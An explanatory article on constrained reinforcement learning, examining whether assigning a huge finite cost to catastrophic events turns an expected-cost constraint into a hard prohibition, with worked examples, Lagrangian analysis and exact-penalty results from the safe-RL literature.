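# Huge costs for catastrophic events in expected-cost constraints, and whether they act as hard constraints

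## Expected-cost constraints and how agents are trained under them

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a second quantity, the cost of its behaviour, within a limit. Engineers use it when a single score cannot capture everything they care about. In *Lecture 10* of a university course on reinforcement learning, Poupart (2025) gives the examples of a car that should reach its destination quickly while keeping its probability of a collision below a threshold, and a network that should carry as much traffic as it can while keeping delay within a limit.

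The most common version limits the average cost over many runs. This works for fuel, wear or delay, because low costs on some runs can offset high costs on others. It works less well for a catastrophe, meaning an event the designer wants never to happen. The simplest remedy is to assign the catastrophe an enormous cost and leave the rest of the method unchanged. Whether this turns the limit on the average into an outright prohibition depends on how the limit is used in training.

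### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of trial-and-error learning is the Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state s, and the agent takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r(s, a). The world then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each available action in every state. An episode is one run from start to finish.

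The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Usually, the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value. Both the policy and the world involve chance, so the return varies between episodes, and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π).

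A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost, which arrives step by step just as the reward does. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. According to its publisher, Routledge, the book deals with a single controller that has several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput, and that minimises one of them subject to inequality constraints on the others. Researchers who train neural networks took the model over almost unchanged. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), for instance, each transition from one state to the next carries a cost, and the policies that count as feasible are those whose expected total cost does not exceed a given limit. With one kind of cost, the problem reads:

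maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode under the policy π, and the budget d is the highest expected total cost that the designer allows.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety requirement and how they relate to one another. The expected-cost constraint comes first in the list, and roughly half of the representative algorithms in the survey's table address it. Wachi, Shen and Sui say it is popular because expected cost has the same structure as expected return, so the same methods can estimate or improve both. A more recent survey, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025), still assumes expected cumulative cost unless otherwise stated.

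Wachi and colleagues restrict the cost of each step to between 0 and 1, and they note that this loses no generality. Multiplying every cost and the budget by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are feasible. A cost is therefore large or small only relative to the budget and the other costs.

The second is the discount, which in most definitions also applies to costs. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1,000 at step 500 adds less than 7 to the discounted total. To make a late catastrophe count as much as an early one, a designer has to set the cost discount to 1, which causes no problems when episodes have a fixed length. C(π) is then the average total cost per episode, and the examples below use this definition.

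### A limit on the average and a limit on every episode

With a budget of d = 1, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode satisfies the constraint. So does a policy that incurs no cost in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and a cost of 1,000 in the remaining one, because its expected cost is also 1. If the second policy earns slightly more reward, it is the better solution.

A limit of 1 on every single episode would separate the two policies, because the first passes and the second fails. Wachi and colleagues also list this stricter requirement, that the total cost of an episode stay within the threshold with probability 1. Its formula looks much like the expected-cost one, but the two differ in whether the average is taken before or after comparing with the threshold. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses one symbol for the cost of a particular episode and another for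 its expectation, and the standard limit applies only to the expectation. There are also intermediate forms, such as a cap on the probability that an episode goes over the threshold, which Gu, Yang and colleagues list alongside the expected-cost version in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates the constrained model with a plant that must stay below a maximum temperature. It notes that the guarantee is only statistical, so individual violations remain possible as long as the expected cost over many episodes stays below the threshold. This may be adequate for a plant that degrades a little each time it overheats, but not for one that would explode.

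The term "hard constraint" can be confusing in this field because it is used in two senses. Kushwaha and colleagues at one point describe the constrained model as "treating costs as hard constraints", meaning that the budget is a condition on the solution rather than another term in a weighted sum. Elsewhere in the same survey, they use the term for requirements that allow no violation at any step. Only a hard constraint in the second sense rules an event out. For a catastrophe, it requires the probability to be zero, which an expected-cost constraint with a positive budget does not by itself impose.

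### The Lagrangian

Most training methods for this problem do not handle the constraint directly. They fold it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that acts as the price, in reward, of one unit of cost. The combined objective is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

Training adjusts the policy to maximize L and λ to minimize it. If a policy goes over budget, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without limit, so no such policy can be optimal. If a policy stays under budget, the bracket is negative and L is smallest when λ is zero, which leaves the plain return. Choosing the policy to maximize L, when λ is then set to minimize it, is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

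In practice one would like to work in the opposite order, fixing the Lagrange multipliers, finding the best policy for them, and then adjusting them. The two orders need not agree in general, but for constrained decision processes they do under fairly mild conditions. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* proves that, under appropriate conditions, there is no gap between the linear program that expresses the constrained problem and its dual, in which the multipliers are the unknowns.

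Suppose a delivery robot can work in two ways. The careful way earns a return of 5 per episode and has no cost, while the fast way earns 8 but damages goods at a cost of 4. With an expected-cost budget of 1 per episode, the robot does best by going fast in a random quarter of its episodes, which gives an expected cost of 1 and an expected return of 5.75. Optimal policies for constrained problems may generally have to randomise in this way, a result that Kushwaha and colleagues trace to Altman's book.

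The matching multiplier is λ = 0.75. Working fast adds 3 to the reward and 4 to the cost, so at this λ the weighted extra cost cancels the extra reward, and L is 5.75 whether the robot works fast or carefully. At any lower λ, working fast gives the higher L, and at any higher λ, working carefully does. The best policy uses the whole cost budget, because an optimiser will incur permitted cost wherever doing so increases reward.

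### One round of training

In a real application, the agent's policy is a neural network. The agent has no list of options with known costs, so it has to estimate everything from experience. As it learns, it updates both the policy and the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty on expected cost. Poupart describes this procedure for PPO-Lagrange, which combines the Lagrangian with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training method that limits how much the policy can change in one step.

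At the start of each round, the agent runs its current policy for several episodes and records the states, actions, rewards and costs. The procedure totals the rewards and costs separately for each episode, then averages each total across episodes to estimate J(π) and C(π).

The policy-gradient step then adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that should increase L. If an action turned out better than expected, the step makes it more probable in that state, and if it turned out worse, less probable, in proportion to the difference. The calculation needs only the policy's own probabilities and the recorded outcomes, so the agent can learn without a model of how the world works. When there is a cost, the step takes the reward above expectation and subtracts λ times the cost above expectation. If an action brought 2 more reward and 3 more cost than expected, the result is +0.5 at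 λ = 0.5, which makes the action more likely, and −1 at λ = 1, which makes it less likely.

The expectations in this comparison come from a critic, a second network trained to predict the return from a given state under the current policy. Another critic usually predicts cost. Comparing each outcome with the predicted value gives a much steadier training signal than using raw totals.

The remaining step is the dual update, which moves the price. *CSPO* (2026) gives the classical rule, here in the present notation:

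new λ = max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

The step size η is a small positive number. If the measured cost exceeds the budget, λ rises by an amount proportional to the excess; if the cost is below the budget, λ falls, though never below zero. Because each change adds to the last, λ accumulates violations over training. Implementations differ. Poupart, for example, starts λ at 1, adjusts it after each episode and before the policy step, and passes it through a smooth function that keeps the result positive.

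Suppose the delivery robot is trained with η = 0.1 and, for simplicity, that it finds the best way of working at each λ before λ changes. Starting from λ = 0, it goes fast and exceeds the cost limit by 3, so λ rises by 0.3 a round, to 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.9. At 0.9 the careful way is better. The robot then stays 1 below the limit each round, and λ falls to 0.8 and then 0.7. At 0.7 the fast way is better again, and λ jumps to 1.0. The pattern then repeats every four rounds, one fast and three careful. The average over the cycle is exactly the optimal mixture, with an average cost of 1.

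This is reassuring about the average cost, but less so about the cost at any given moment. In one round out of four, the current policy costs four times the budget, and a designer who stopped training in that round would deploy that policy. Real training runs tend to move more smoothly because they take small policy steps, but they carry the same risk. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian method does not guarantee that the constraint is strictly satisfied before the method converges, and that the agent may break the constraint while λ is still too low, or learn too slowly if λ starts too high. The survey table of Wachi and colleagues lists no theoretical guarantee of optimality or safety for PPO-Lagrangian. Altman's theorems apply to the exact problem, which a neural network trained on samples solves only approximately.

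### A fixed penalty is a frozen multiplier

Many designers skip the dual update. They subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something undesirable happens and then run ordinary reinforcement learning. This is less of a departure than it looks. Multiply out the Lagrangian and it becomes J(π) − λC(π) + λd. For a fixed λ the last term is a constant that no policy can affect, so the best policy is the one that maximises the expected sum of r − λc, where c is the cost at each step. That is a reward with a penalty in it. A hand-picked penalty of λ per unit of cost is thus the same objective as the Lagrangian with the multiplier frozen at that value. (The identity requires the same discount for reward and cost, as Wachi and colleagues note.)

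Fixing the penalty leaves the budget out of the objective. With the penalty fixed at 0.5, the delivery robot always goes fast and incurs four times the cost the designer wanted to allow. At 1, it never goes fast and gives up reward it could have earned within the budget. No feedback corrects either mistake. Kushwaha and colleagues make the same objection to weighted sums in general, that the weights need tuning and nothing ensures that the result respects the constraint.

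Freezing the multiplier also makes the scale of the cost redundant. A cost of 1,000 with a multiplier of 1 takes the same amount off the reward as a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 1,000. When the multiplier is updated during training, the two settings differ, because the cost also counts toward the measured total that the dual update compares with the budget.

### The proposal

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. One example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Christiano judges a learning algorithm separately on the probability of a catastrophe and the reward the algorithm earns if none occurs.

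The proposal examined here instead includes the catastrophe in the ordinary cost total. The designer marks it in the training signal as a single event with a very large cost M, the catastrophe cost. The idea has some precedent in the literature. Kushwaha and colleagues mention that one can encode a requirement of no violations by sending the agent, upon any violation, into a failure state that it cannot leave, with a "heavy penalty" whose size they do not specify.

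If p(π) is the probability of a catastrophe in an episode and the event can happen at most once, the expected cost becomes M × p(π) plus the expected ordinary costs. The budget stays at d, so p(π) can be at most d/M if there are no ordinary costs. A catastrophe now subtracts λM, the effective penalty, from the agent's objective, and the dual update still raises or lowers the multiplier λ each round. The critics, the policy-gradient step and the dual update are unchanged, but the cost they use is now almost always zero and very occasionally M.

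## What a huge cost does to the constraint itself

The hope that a large enough cost will keep an agent out of danger appears in the research literature too. *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduces the constrained model by explaining that an agent that takes an unsafe action "will receive a huge cost that punishes risky attempts". The paper offers this as an intuition, and its theorems are about the convergence of a training method. We can check the intuition with a little arithmetic. Suppose the designer knows every probability exactly and can compute the best policy without any training, so that anything that still goes wrong is due to the constraint rather than the learning.

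### The implied risk cap

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, study processes with error states, such as a chemical plant that may explode once its temperature or pressure passes some threshold. They define a policy's risk as the probability that an episode ends in an error state. If the agent incurs a cost of 1 for reaching an error state and no other costs, the total undiscounted cost of an episode is 1 with probability equal to the risk and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost equals the risk.

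With a charge of M instead of 1, the constraint reads Mp ≤ d, which is the limit already stated:

p ≤ d/M

An expected-cost constraint implies a cap on the probability of catastrophe, equal to the budget divided by the catastrophe's cost, M. With a budget of 1, an M of 1,000 permits a catastrophe in one episode out of a thousand, and an M of 1,000,000 permits one in a million. The cap shrinks as M grows, but no finite M brings it to zero.

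The cap also holds when the unsafe condition lasts for several steps and the agent incurs a cost of M at each one. The expected cost is then M times the expected number of unsafe steps, and that number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step. Wachi and colleagues use this result, known as Boole's inequality, to show that a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is a conservative substitute for a limit on the probability of any unsafe step. It can be very conservative. If every accident leaves the robot in the unsafe area for 20 steps, each accident costs 20M, and the constraint permits only a twentieth of the risk the designer intended.

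Two extreme settings do give a probability of zero. One is a budget of zero, since Mp ≤ 0 forces p = 0 for any positive M, whether the cost is 1 or a million. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, use the fact that when a damage signal can only be 0 or 1, requiring it to stay at 0 with probability one is the same as requiring its expected total to be 0. This equivalence depends on costs never being negative, because otherwise a negative cost in one episode could offset damage in another. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that designers usually set the budget above zero, and that the positive average cost this permits is incompatible with a constraint meant to hold in every state. A zero budget also causes problems for the Lagrange multiplier, because no policy can stay strictly below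 it.

The other extreme is an infinite cost, which decision-process models use to require that a system stay within its permitted set with probability one, according to *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024). *Saute RL* (2022) uses the same device. It works because any positive chance of an infinite cost makes the expected cost infinite, so a policy with a finite expected cost can have no such chance. This argument fails for finite costs. A one-in-a-billion chance of a cost of 1,000,000 adds only 0.001 to the expected cost, which is well within a budget of 1. *Saute RL* adds that a large finite penalty approximates an infinite one well in many practical cases, with possible exceptions, but there the penalty is part of the objective, not of a constraint with a budget.

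### Only the ratio matters

The cap is d/M, so raising M tenfold has the same effect as cutting d to a tenth. Multiplying both by the same number changes nothing, as with costs in general. For example, a cost of 1,000,000 with a budget of 1 permits the same policies as a cost of 1,000 with a budget of 0.001, or a cost of 1 with a budget of 0.000001.

If a designer sets the cost of a catastrophe at 1,000,000 and the budget at 10,000, perhaps because other costs in the system run into the thousands, the constraint permits a catastrophe in one episode out of a hundred.

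This is still an improvement on a bare penalty, because d/M gives an upper bound on the remaining risk. Geibel and Wysotzki object to giving error states a large negative reward because the designer then doesn't know how large that risk is. They let the user set the tolerable probability directly, as a threshold ω between 0 and 1. If costs are undiscounted and nothing else counts toward the budget, their constraint is equivalent to the huge-cost constraint when ω = d/M.

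### When ordinary costs share the budget

Most agents incur some ordinary costs as well, such as wear, delay or scratched goods. If a policy's ordinary costs average O per episode, the constraint becomes Mp + O ≤ d, and the cap becomes

p ≤ (d − O)/M

Each policy now has its own cap on catastrophe probability, which depends on how much of the budget its ordinary costs use. Suppose d = 1, M = 10,000, and a delivery robot does 0.6 of ordinary damage per episode. The permitted catastrophe probability is 0.4/10,000, or 0.00004. If engineers then fit better packaging and ordinary damage falls to 0.2, the permitted probability doubles to 0.00008. The packaging frees some of the budget, and an agent that gets more reward by taking risks will use it, even though nobody decided to accept more catastrophes.

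Sharing one budget also means that raising M and lowering d have different effects. Cutting d from 1 to 0.1 would leave the robot unable to comply, because its ordinary damage alone exceeds 0.1. Raising M tenfold tightens the cap on catastrophes without changing the allowance for scratches. This is the best practical reason for preferring a large M to a small d. A designer who wants separate allowances can write two constraints, each with its own budget, and Yu and colleagues note that their method extends easily to several constraints.

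### A safe policy and a fast one

Suppose an agent can follow one of two policies. The safe one earns 8 per episode and never causes a catastrophe. The fast one earns 10 and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.001. Only catastrophes have a cost, and the budget for expected cost is 1.

At M = 1,000, the fast policy has an expected cost of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. This is within the budget, so the constraint allows the policy and the agent uses it in every episode. Although the catastrophe's cost is a thousand times the budget, it has not changed the agent's behaviour.

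At M = 10,000, the fast policy has an expected cost of 10, which violates the constraint. The agent can still do better than the safe policy alone by choosing between the two at random at the start of each episode. If it picks the fast policy with probability q, its expected cost is 10q and its expected return is 8 + 2q. The best permitted choice is q = 0.1, which uses the whole budget and gives an expected return of 8.2. The catastrophe probability is then 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, exactly the implied risk cap.

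The same calculation works for any M above 1,000. The agent uses the fast policy in a fraction 1,000/M of its episodes, and the probability of catastrophe is 1/M.

| Catastrophe cost M | Catastrophe probability | Share of fast episodes | Expected return | Multiplier λ | Effective penalty λM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 100% | 10 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10% | 8.2 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
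| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 1% | 8.02 | 0.02 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.1% | 8.002 | 0.002 | 2,000 |

In the last row, the agent takes the risk in one in a thousand episodes for an average gain of 0.002. Few designers would think that gain worth any chance of a catastrophe. But a policy that left some of the budget unused would earn slightly less.

The example favors the method in one respect because it includes a policy with no risk. Geibel and Wysotzki think that completely avoiding error states is generally impossible. If the safest policy still fails once in 100,000 episodes and the budget is 1, no policy satisfies the constraint once M exceeds 100,000, and raising the multiplier can't change that.

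### The effective penalty

The last two columns of the table show what the agent loses, in the objective it actually maximises, when a catastrophe occurs. The Lagrangian for the mixed policy is

L = 8 + 2q − λ(0.001Mq − 1)

Each unit of q adds 2 in reward and subtracts 0.001λM in weighted cost. As with the delivery robot, the mixture can be optimal only when the two are equal, which means λM = 2,000. When the designer raises M from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the correct multiplier falls from 0.2 to 0.002, and the product does not move. (At M = 1,000 any multiplier between 0 and 2 is consistent with the optimum, because the fast policy fits the budget exactly.)

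The penalty for a catastrophe is λM. Raising M leaves this penalty unchanged because λ falls in proportion. The fast policy brings 2 more reward than the other for 0.001 more risk, so the agent breaks even when a catastrophe takes 2,000 off its reward, whatever the value of M. Raising M does make catastrophes rarer, because it lowers the probability of catastrophe that the constraint allows.

With more policies to choose from, the effective penalty λM can change with M, but only in steps. Suppose the agent also has a moderate policy that earns 9.5 with a catastrophe probability of 0.0002. Moving from safe to moderate gains 1.5 in reward for 0.0002 in risk, a rate of 7,500 per catastrophe. Moving from moderate to fast gains 0.5 for another 0.0008, a rate of 625. At M = 2,000, the cap of 0.0005 lies between the moderate and fast policies, and λM is 625. At M = 10,000, the cap of 0.0001 lies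 between the safe and moderate policies, and λM is 7,500, where it stays for every larger M. In general, λM is the slope of the curve that gives the best return for each level of permitted risk, and d/M determines the agent's position on that curve. This holds as long as only catastrophe risk uses up the budget. If the agent can also gain reward by incurring ordinary costs, those costs help determine λ, and M then has more influence on the penalty.

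Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) prove in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that, when the class of policies is rich enough, adjusting the weights on safety in the reward traces out the same trade-offs as adjusting the required probabilities. They also warn that no simple relation connects a given weight to a given probability. In the two-policy example, raising the fixed penalty from 1,999 to 2,001 lowers the catastrophe probability from 0.001 to zero. A finite penalty can therefore rule out a catastrophe when there is no budget that lowers the penalty.

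When the multiplier is exactly 2,000, every mixture of the safe and fast policies has the same value of L, so the budget is needed to select the 0.1 per cent mixture. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this difficulty isn't limited to toy examples with catastrophes. In the paper's example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible outside them. A simple randomised policy solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure that the agent learns a policy that meets both requirements. An agent trained with the correct multiplier may therefore learn a policy that breaks the constraint, and if the cost signal includes a catastrophe, that policy could be the fast one.

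### Catastrophes late in an episode

The cap above is for undiscounted costs. With a discount of γ = 0.99, the factor γ^t is about 0.0066 at step 500, so a catastrophe cost of 10,000 counts as 66. If catastrophes can happen only at that step, a budget of 1 permits one in about 1.5 per cent of episodes, rather than the 0.01 per cent the designer expected.

Later in the episode, the constraint stops binding altogether. Once γ^t × M has fallen below d, even a catastrophe that is certain to happen stays within the budget. With M = 10,000 and d = 1, this happens from step 917 onwards. Multiplying M by a hundred delays that point by only 458 steps, to step 1,375. The discount also rewards delay, since an agent that can put off the dangerous part of its task incurs a lower expected cost for the same risk. Yu and colleagues define their cost constraint with a discount factor strictly below 1 and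 no fixed end to the episode, so a huge cost in their model shrinks in the same way.

A designer can compensate by raising M to d/(δγ^T), where δ is the tolerable catastrophe probability and T is the last step that matters. For δ = 0.001 and T = 500, the cost must be about 152,000, compared with 1,000 without discounting. Paternain and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind, but it covers only the steps up to T. It also assumes that some policy exists whose probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most γ^T(1 − γ)δ, which is about one in 15 million for these numbers.

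Removing the discount on costs solves the problem in theory, but designers may have reasons to keep the discount. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained control policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their analysis uses episodes of fixed length, where an undiscounted cost gives an exact bound on the probability of leaving the safe set. In practice, however, they found that a discount below 1 and a smoothed version of the cost worked better, so they calculated how the discount changes the bound. Their cost applies to every unsafe step and comes with a small allowance at each step. The discount shrinks this allowance too, so it weakens the bound less than in the single-event case. Even so, at γ = 0.99 and T = 500, their formula multiplies the guaranteed risk by about 30. A designer who aimed for a risk of 0.001 would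 only be guaranteed a risk of at most 0.03. Mestres and colleagues point out that a smaller allowance restores the original guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative.

### Many deployments

The budget applies to one episode, and a deployed system may run a great many. If each episode carries an independent catastrophe probability p, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n episodes is

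1 − (1 − p)^n

If each episode independently carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million episodes is 63 per cent. A company with 10,000 robots that each make 100 deliveries a day would reach that many episodes in one day, counting each delivery as an episode.

The expected number of catastrophes is np whether or not the robots fail independently, so with np = 1 the designer should expect one catastrophe on average. If one hidden fault can strike many robots at once, the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower, but the catastrophes happen together.

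Holding the risk per episode at R/n keeps the risk over the whole deployment below R, and this requires a catastrophe cost M of dn/R. With a budget d of 1, a million episodes (n) and a tolerable overall risk R of 1 per cent, M is 100 million. Mestres and colleagues do the same division within a single episode, splitting the permitted probability δ equally among the T + 1 steps. That is easier because the designer fixes the length of an episode in advance. The number of episodes over a product's life depends on how well the product sells, so nobody knows it when the agent is trained.

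### Rare disasters and frequent small costs

The constraint still has the weakness seen earlier, because a limit on the average allows a rare large cost whenever it allows a steady small one with the same mean. Oh's lecture slides from Seoul National University, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason expectation constraints make it hard to reduce the probability of failure.

A catastrophe cost doesn't fix this, because it puts the catastrophe on the same scale as everything else. Suppose the agent from the earlier example (without the moderate policy) also has a careless policy that earns 8.3 and scratches the goods in every episode, at a cost of 1. With d = 1 and M = 5,000, the careless policy meets the constraint exactly. So does the optimal policy, a mixture that goes fast in a fifth of its episodes, earns 8.4, and causes a catastrophe once in 5,000 episodes. The mixture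 earns 0.1 more reward by replacing certain scratches with a chance of catastrophe, and the measured expected cost is 1 in both cases.

When M is above about 6,700, the careless policy is the better use of the budget, so the agent stops going fast. This is one way a finite cost can rule out a catastrophe. But the threshold depends on how much reward the scratches bring. If the careless policy earned only 8.03, the agent would keep taking the risk until M reached about 67,000.

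## When a finite cost is enough to rule out the catastrophe

In the two-policy example, a fixed penalty just above 2,000 is enough to rule out the catastrophe. The agent still earns 8 per episode, the most that any safe policy can earn, so the finite penalty has the same effect here as a hard constraint.

This requires a fixed penalty K rather than one that the dual update can lower. Several research groups have proved that a large enough K rules out the catastrophe in far more general problems, and some have worked out how large K has to be.

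### Exact penalties

In optimisation, an exact penalty is a finite penalty large enough that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. Whether one exists depends on how the penalty behaves close to the limit.

If the agent chooses the fast policy with probability q and the other policy otherwise, the probability of catastrophe is 0.001q. With a penalty of K times that probability, the agent maximises 8 + 2q − 0.001Kq, which is a straight line in q. When K exceeds 2,000, the line slopes downwards, so the best choice is exactly q = 0.

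If the penalty instead grows with the square of the probability, the agent maximises 8 + 2q − K(0.001q)². For any K above a million, the best choice is q = 1,000,000/K, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1,000/K. At K = 1 billion, that is still one in a million. No finite K brings the risk to zero, because the square is almost flat near zero and the first small amount of risk adds almost no penalty, while the reward rises at the same rate as before. Quadratic penalties are popular in numerical optimisation because they are smooth, but that smoothness also makes them inexact here.

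A fixed penalty K for each catastrophe is exact, because its expected value is K times the probability of catastrophe. Squaring the cost signal wouldn't change this. The signal is either 0 or M, so squaring it only replaces the constant M with M².

Each unsafe policy earns some amount more than the best safe policy and adds some probability of catastrophe. To rule out the catastrophe, K has to exceed the extra amount divided by the added probability for every unsafe policy. If there are finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies that don't randomise, so one of them has the highest ratio and a large enough K exists.

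With a continuous range of choices, the ratio of extra reward to added risk may have no upper limit. If a car can follow the vehicle ahead at any distance, and accepting a collision probability p earns it an extra 2√p in reward, the gain per unit of risk is 2/√p, which grows without limit as p shrinks. Under a penalty K, the best choice is p = 1/K², which is small when K is large but never zero. A theorem guaranteeing that a finite penalty rules out the catastrophe therefore needs an assumption that excludes such cases.

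### Safe value functions

In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove such a theorem for deterministic systems, where the current state and action determine the next state. The designer marks certain states as failures. Other states lead to failure whatever the agent does, as when a robot has already driven off the edge of a shelf. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. For the robot, it is the surface of the shelf.

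A value function gives the best discounted return the agent can obtain from each state. Massiani and colleagues call a value function safe if every policy optimal under it avoids failure from every state in the viability kernel and achieves as high a return as any safe policy could. They prove that every penalty above some threshold K* produces a safe value function.

Their main assumption is that failure comes within some fixed time T after the agent leaves the viability kernel. This is necessary because future costs are discounted, so an agent that could delay an inevitable failure arbitrarily long could make any penalty negligible.

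The proof compares the best doomed state with the worst safe one. From a doomed state, the agent can collect at most the highest available reward for T steps, and then it pays a penalty that counts for at least γ^T × K. Raising K pushes this total down without limit. The value of a safe state has a floor, because the agent can always stay safe and never pay the penalty. For a large enough K, leaving the kernel is worse than anything that can happen inside it. Apart from a small correction for the step on which the agent leaves, the threshold is

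K* = (most reward on the way to failure − least value of staying safe) / γ^T

Raising the penalty K above K* doesn't make the optimal policy worse. An agent that never fails never incurs the penalty, so a higher K changes only the values of doomed states, which the optimal agent doesn't visit. The best argument for a huge catastrophe penalty is that a designer who doesn't know K* can choose a value certain to exceed it and, in an exact calculation, do so without making the policy worse.

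The penalty may have to be very large, though, because 1/γ^T grows exponentially with T. Massiani and colleagues write this factor as e^(T/τ), where τ is the agent's planning horizon, the time over which discounting reduces a reward to about 37 per cent of its value. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps. Discounting then multiplies the required penalty by 2.7 if failure comes 100 steps after the point of no return, and by about 23,000 if it comes after 1,000 steps.

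The shelf robot is simple enough for an exact solution. Its reward deliberately encourages falling. The robot loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf, except at the far end, where it loses nothing, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling. Crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time. With a planning horizon of 1, ruling out a fall that lasts 1 unit requires a penalty of about 4.4. A fall of 5 units requires 295, and a fall of 10 units requires almost 44,000. Shortening the planning horizon to 0.1 raises the penalty required for the 1-unit fall to about 4,400.

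Lengthening the horizon lowers the required penalty up to a point. In this example, staying on the shelf means losing reward for a while, and a longer horizon gives those losses more weight, so the required penalty eventually rises again. A better remedy is to apply the penalty earlier. Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the first doomed state when one leads to another. If the penalty is applied when the robot leaves the edge instead of when it hits the floor, it needs to be only about 1.

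#### The satellite example

Massiani and colleagues also computed the threshold for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. It has a thruster and should settle at a set distance from the planet. The discount factor is 0.6, so a penalty nine steps in the future counts for about a hundredth of its size.

If the only reward is 1 for being at rest in the right place, any positive penalty is enough. A satellite that is bound to fail can't earn the reward, so pursuing it never conflicts with staying safe. Designers tend to add intermediate rewards to make learning easier, and these can create a conflict. When the satellite earned 1 for being near the right distance at any speed, it could collect reward while heading for failure, and the penalty had to be at least 111. In another version, the satellite lost 1 whenever it moved fast and a little more for using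 the thruster. Staying safe then reduced its reward in some states, and the minimum penalty rose to 136. In both cases, the penalty had to be about a hundred times larger than the rewards per step.

A designer could therefore often lower the required penalty, K*, by changing the reward. According to Massiani and colleagues, positive rewards inside the viability kernel and negative ones outside it never raise K*. But designers rarely know exactly where the kernel ends.

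#### Failures that take arbitrarily long

The theorem requires a limit on the time to failure, which many standard continuous-time models don't have. If motion varies smoothly with position, a system that starts just outside the viability kernel may take arbitrarily long to fail. In a common model of walking robots, for instance, some robots will inevitably fall but need infinitely many steps to do so.

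Massiani and colleagues respond that the model is wrong near the edge. Numerical studies of walking suggest that a robot that can avoid a fall can stop within two steps, and Massiani and colleagues say this also holds for real robots. Dividing time and space into a finite grid, as in the satellite example, also removes the problem. These points make the theorem usable, but whether its assumption holds for a particular machine is an empirical question.

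### A bound from the time to failure

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a threshold that is easier to calculate. Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian. If the car is close and fast enough, it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. To avoid such states, the agent needs to look ahead no further than the time the car takes to stop.

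In this setting, too, the system is deterministic and failure follows within H steps of the point of no return. The agent pays its penalty differently, though. After a failure it stays in the failure state forever and loses an amount k at every step. Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. An unsafe action can bring at most H steps of r_max followed by an endless series of −k, which has a discounted total of

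(r_max(1 − γ^H) − kγ^H) / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe forever, and that is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

k > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the bound is 1/0.904 − 1, so k has to exceed about 0.106. This penalty applies at every step after the failure, and its discounted sum is k/(1 − γ), so it is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6 at the moment of failure. With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, k has to exceed about 193, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 1,930.

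In the first case, a penalty of about ten times the largest reward per step guarantees safety. In the second, the planning horizon is roughly ten steps but the failure takes fifty steps to occur, so discounting removes most of the penalty. A designer therefore can't tell whether a catastrophe penalty of 1,000 is large enough without knowing γ and H.

Thomas and colleagues based a training method on the bound. The agent learns several models of its environment, uses them to simulate H steps ahead, and recalculates k from the rewards it has seen so far. They tested the method on four simulated robots that had to move forward. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth had to avoid touching the ground with its head. The method had far fewer safety violations than several other safe learning methods, including one that adjusted a Lagrange multiplier, and earned comparable rewards.

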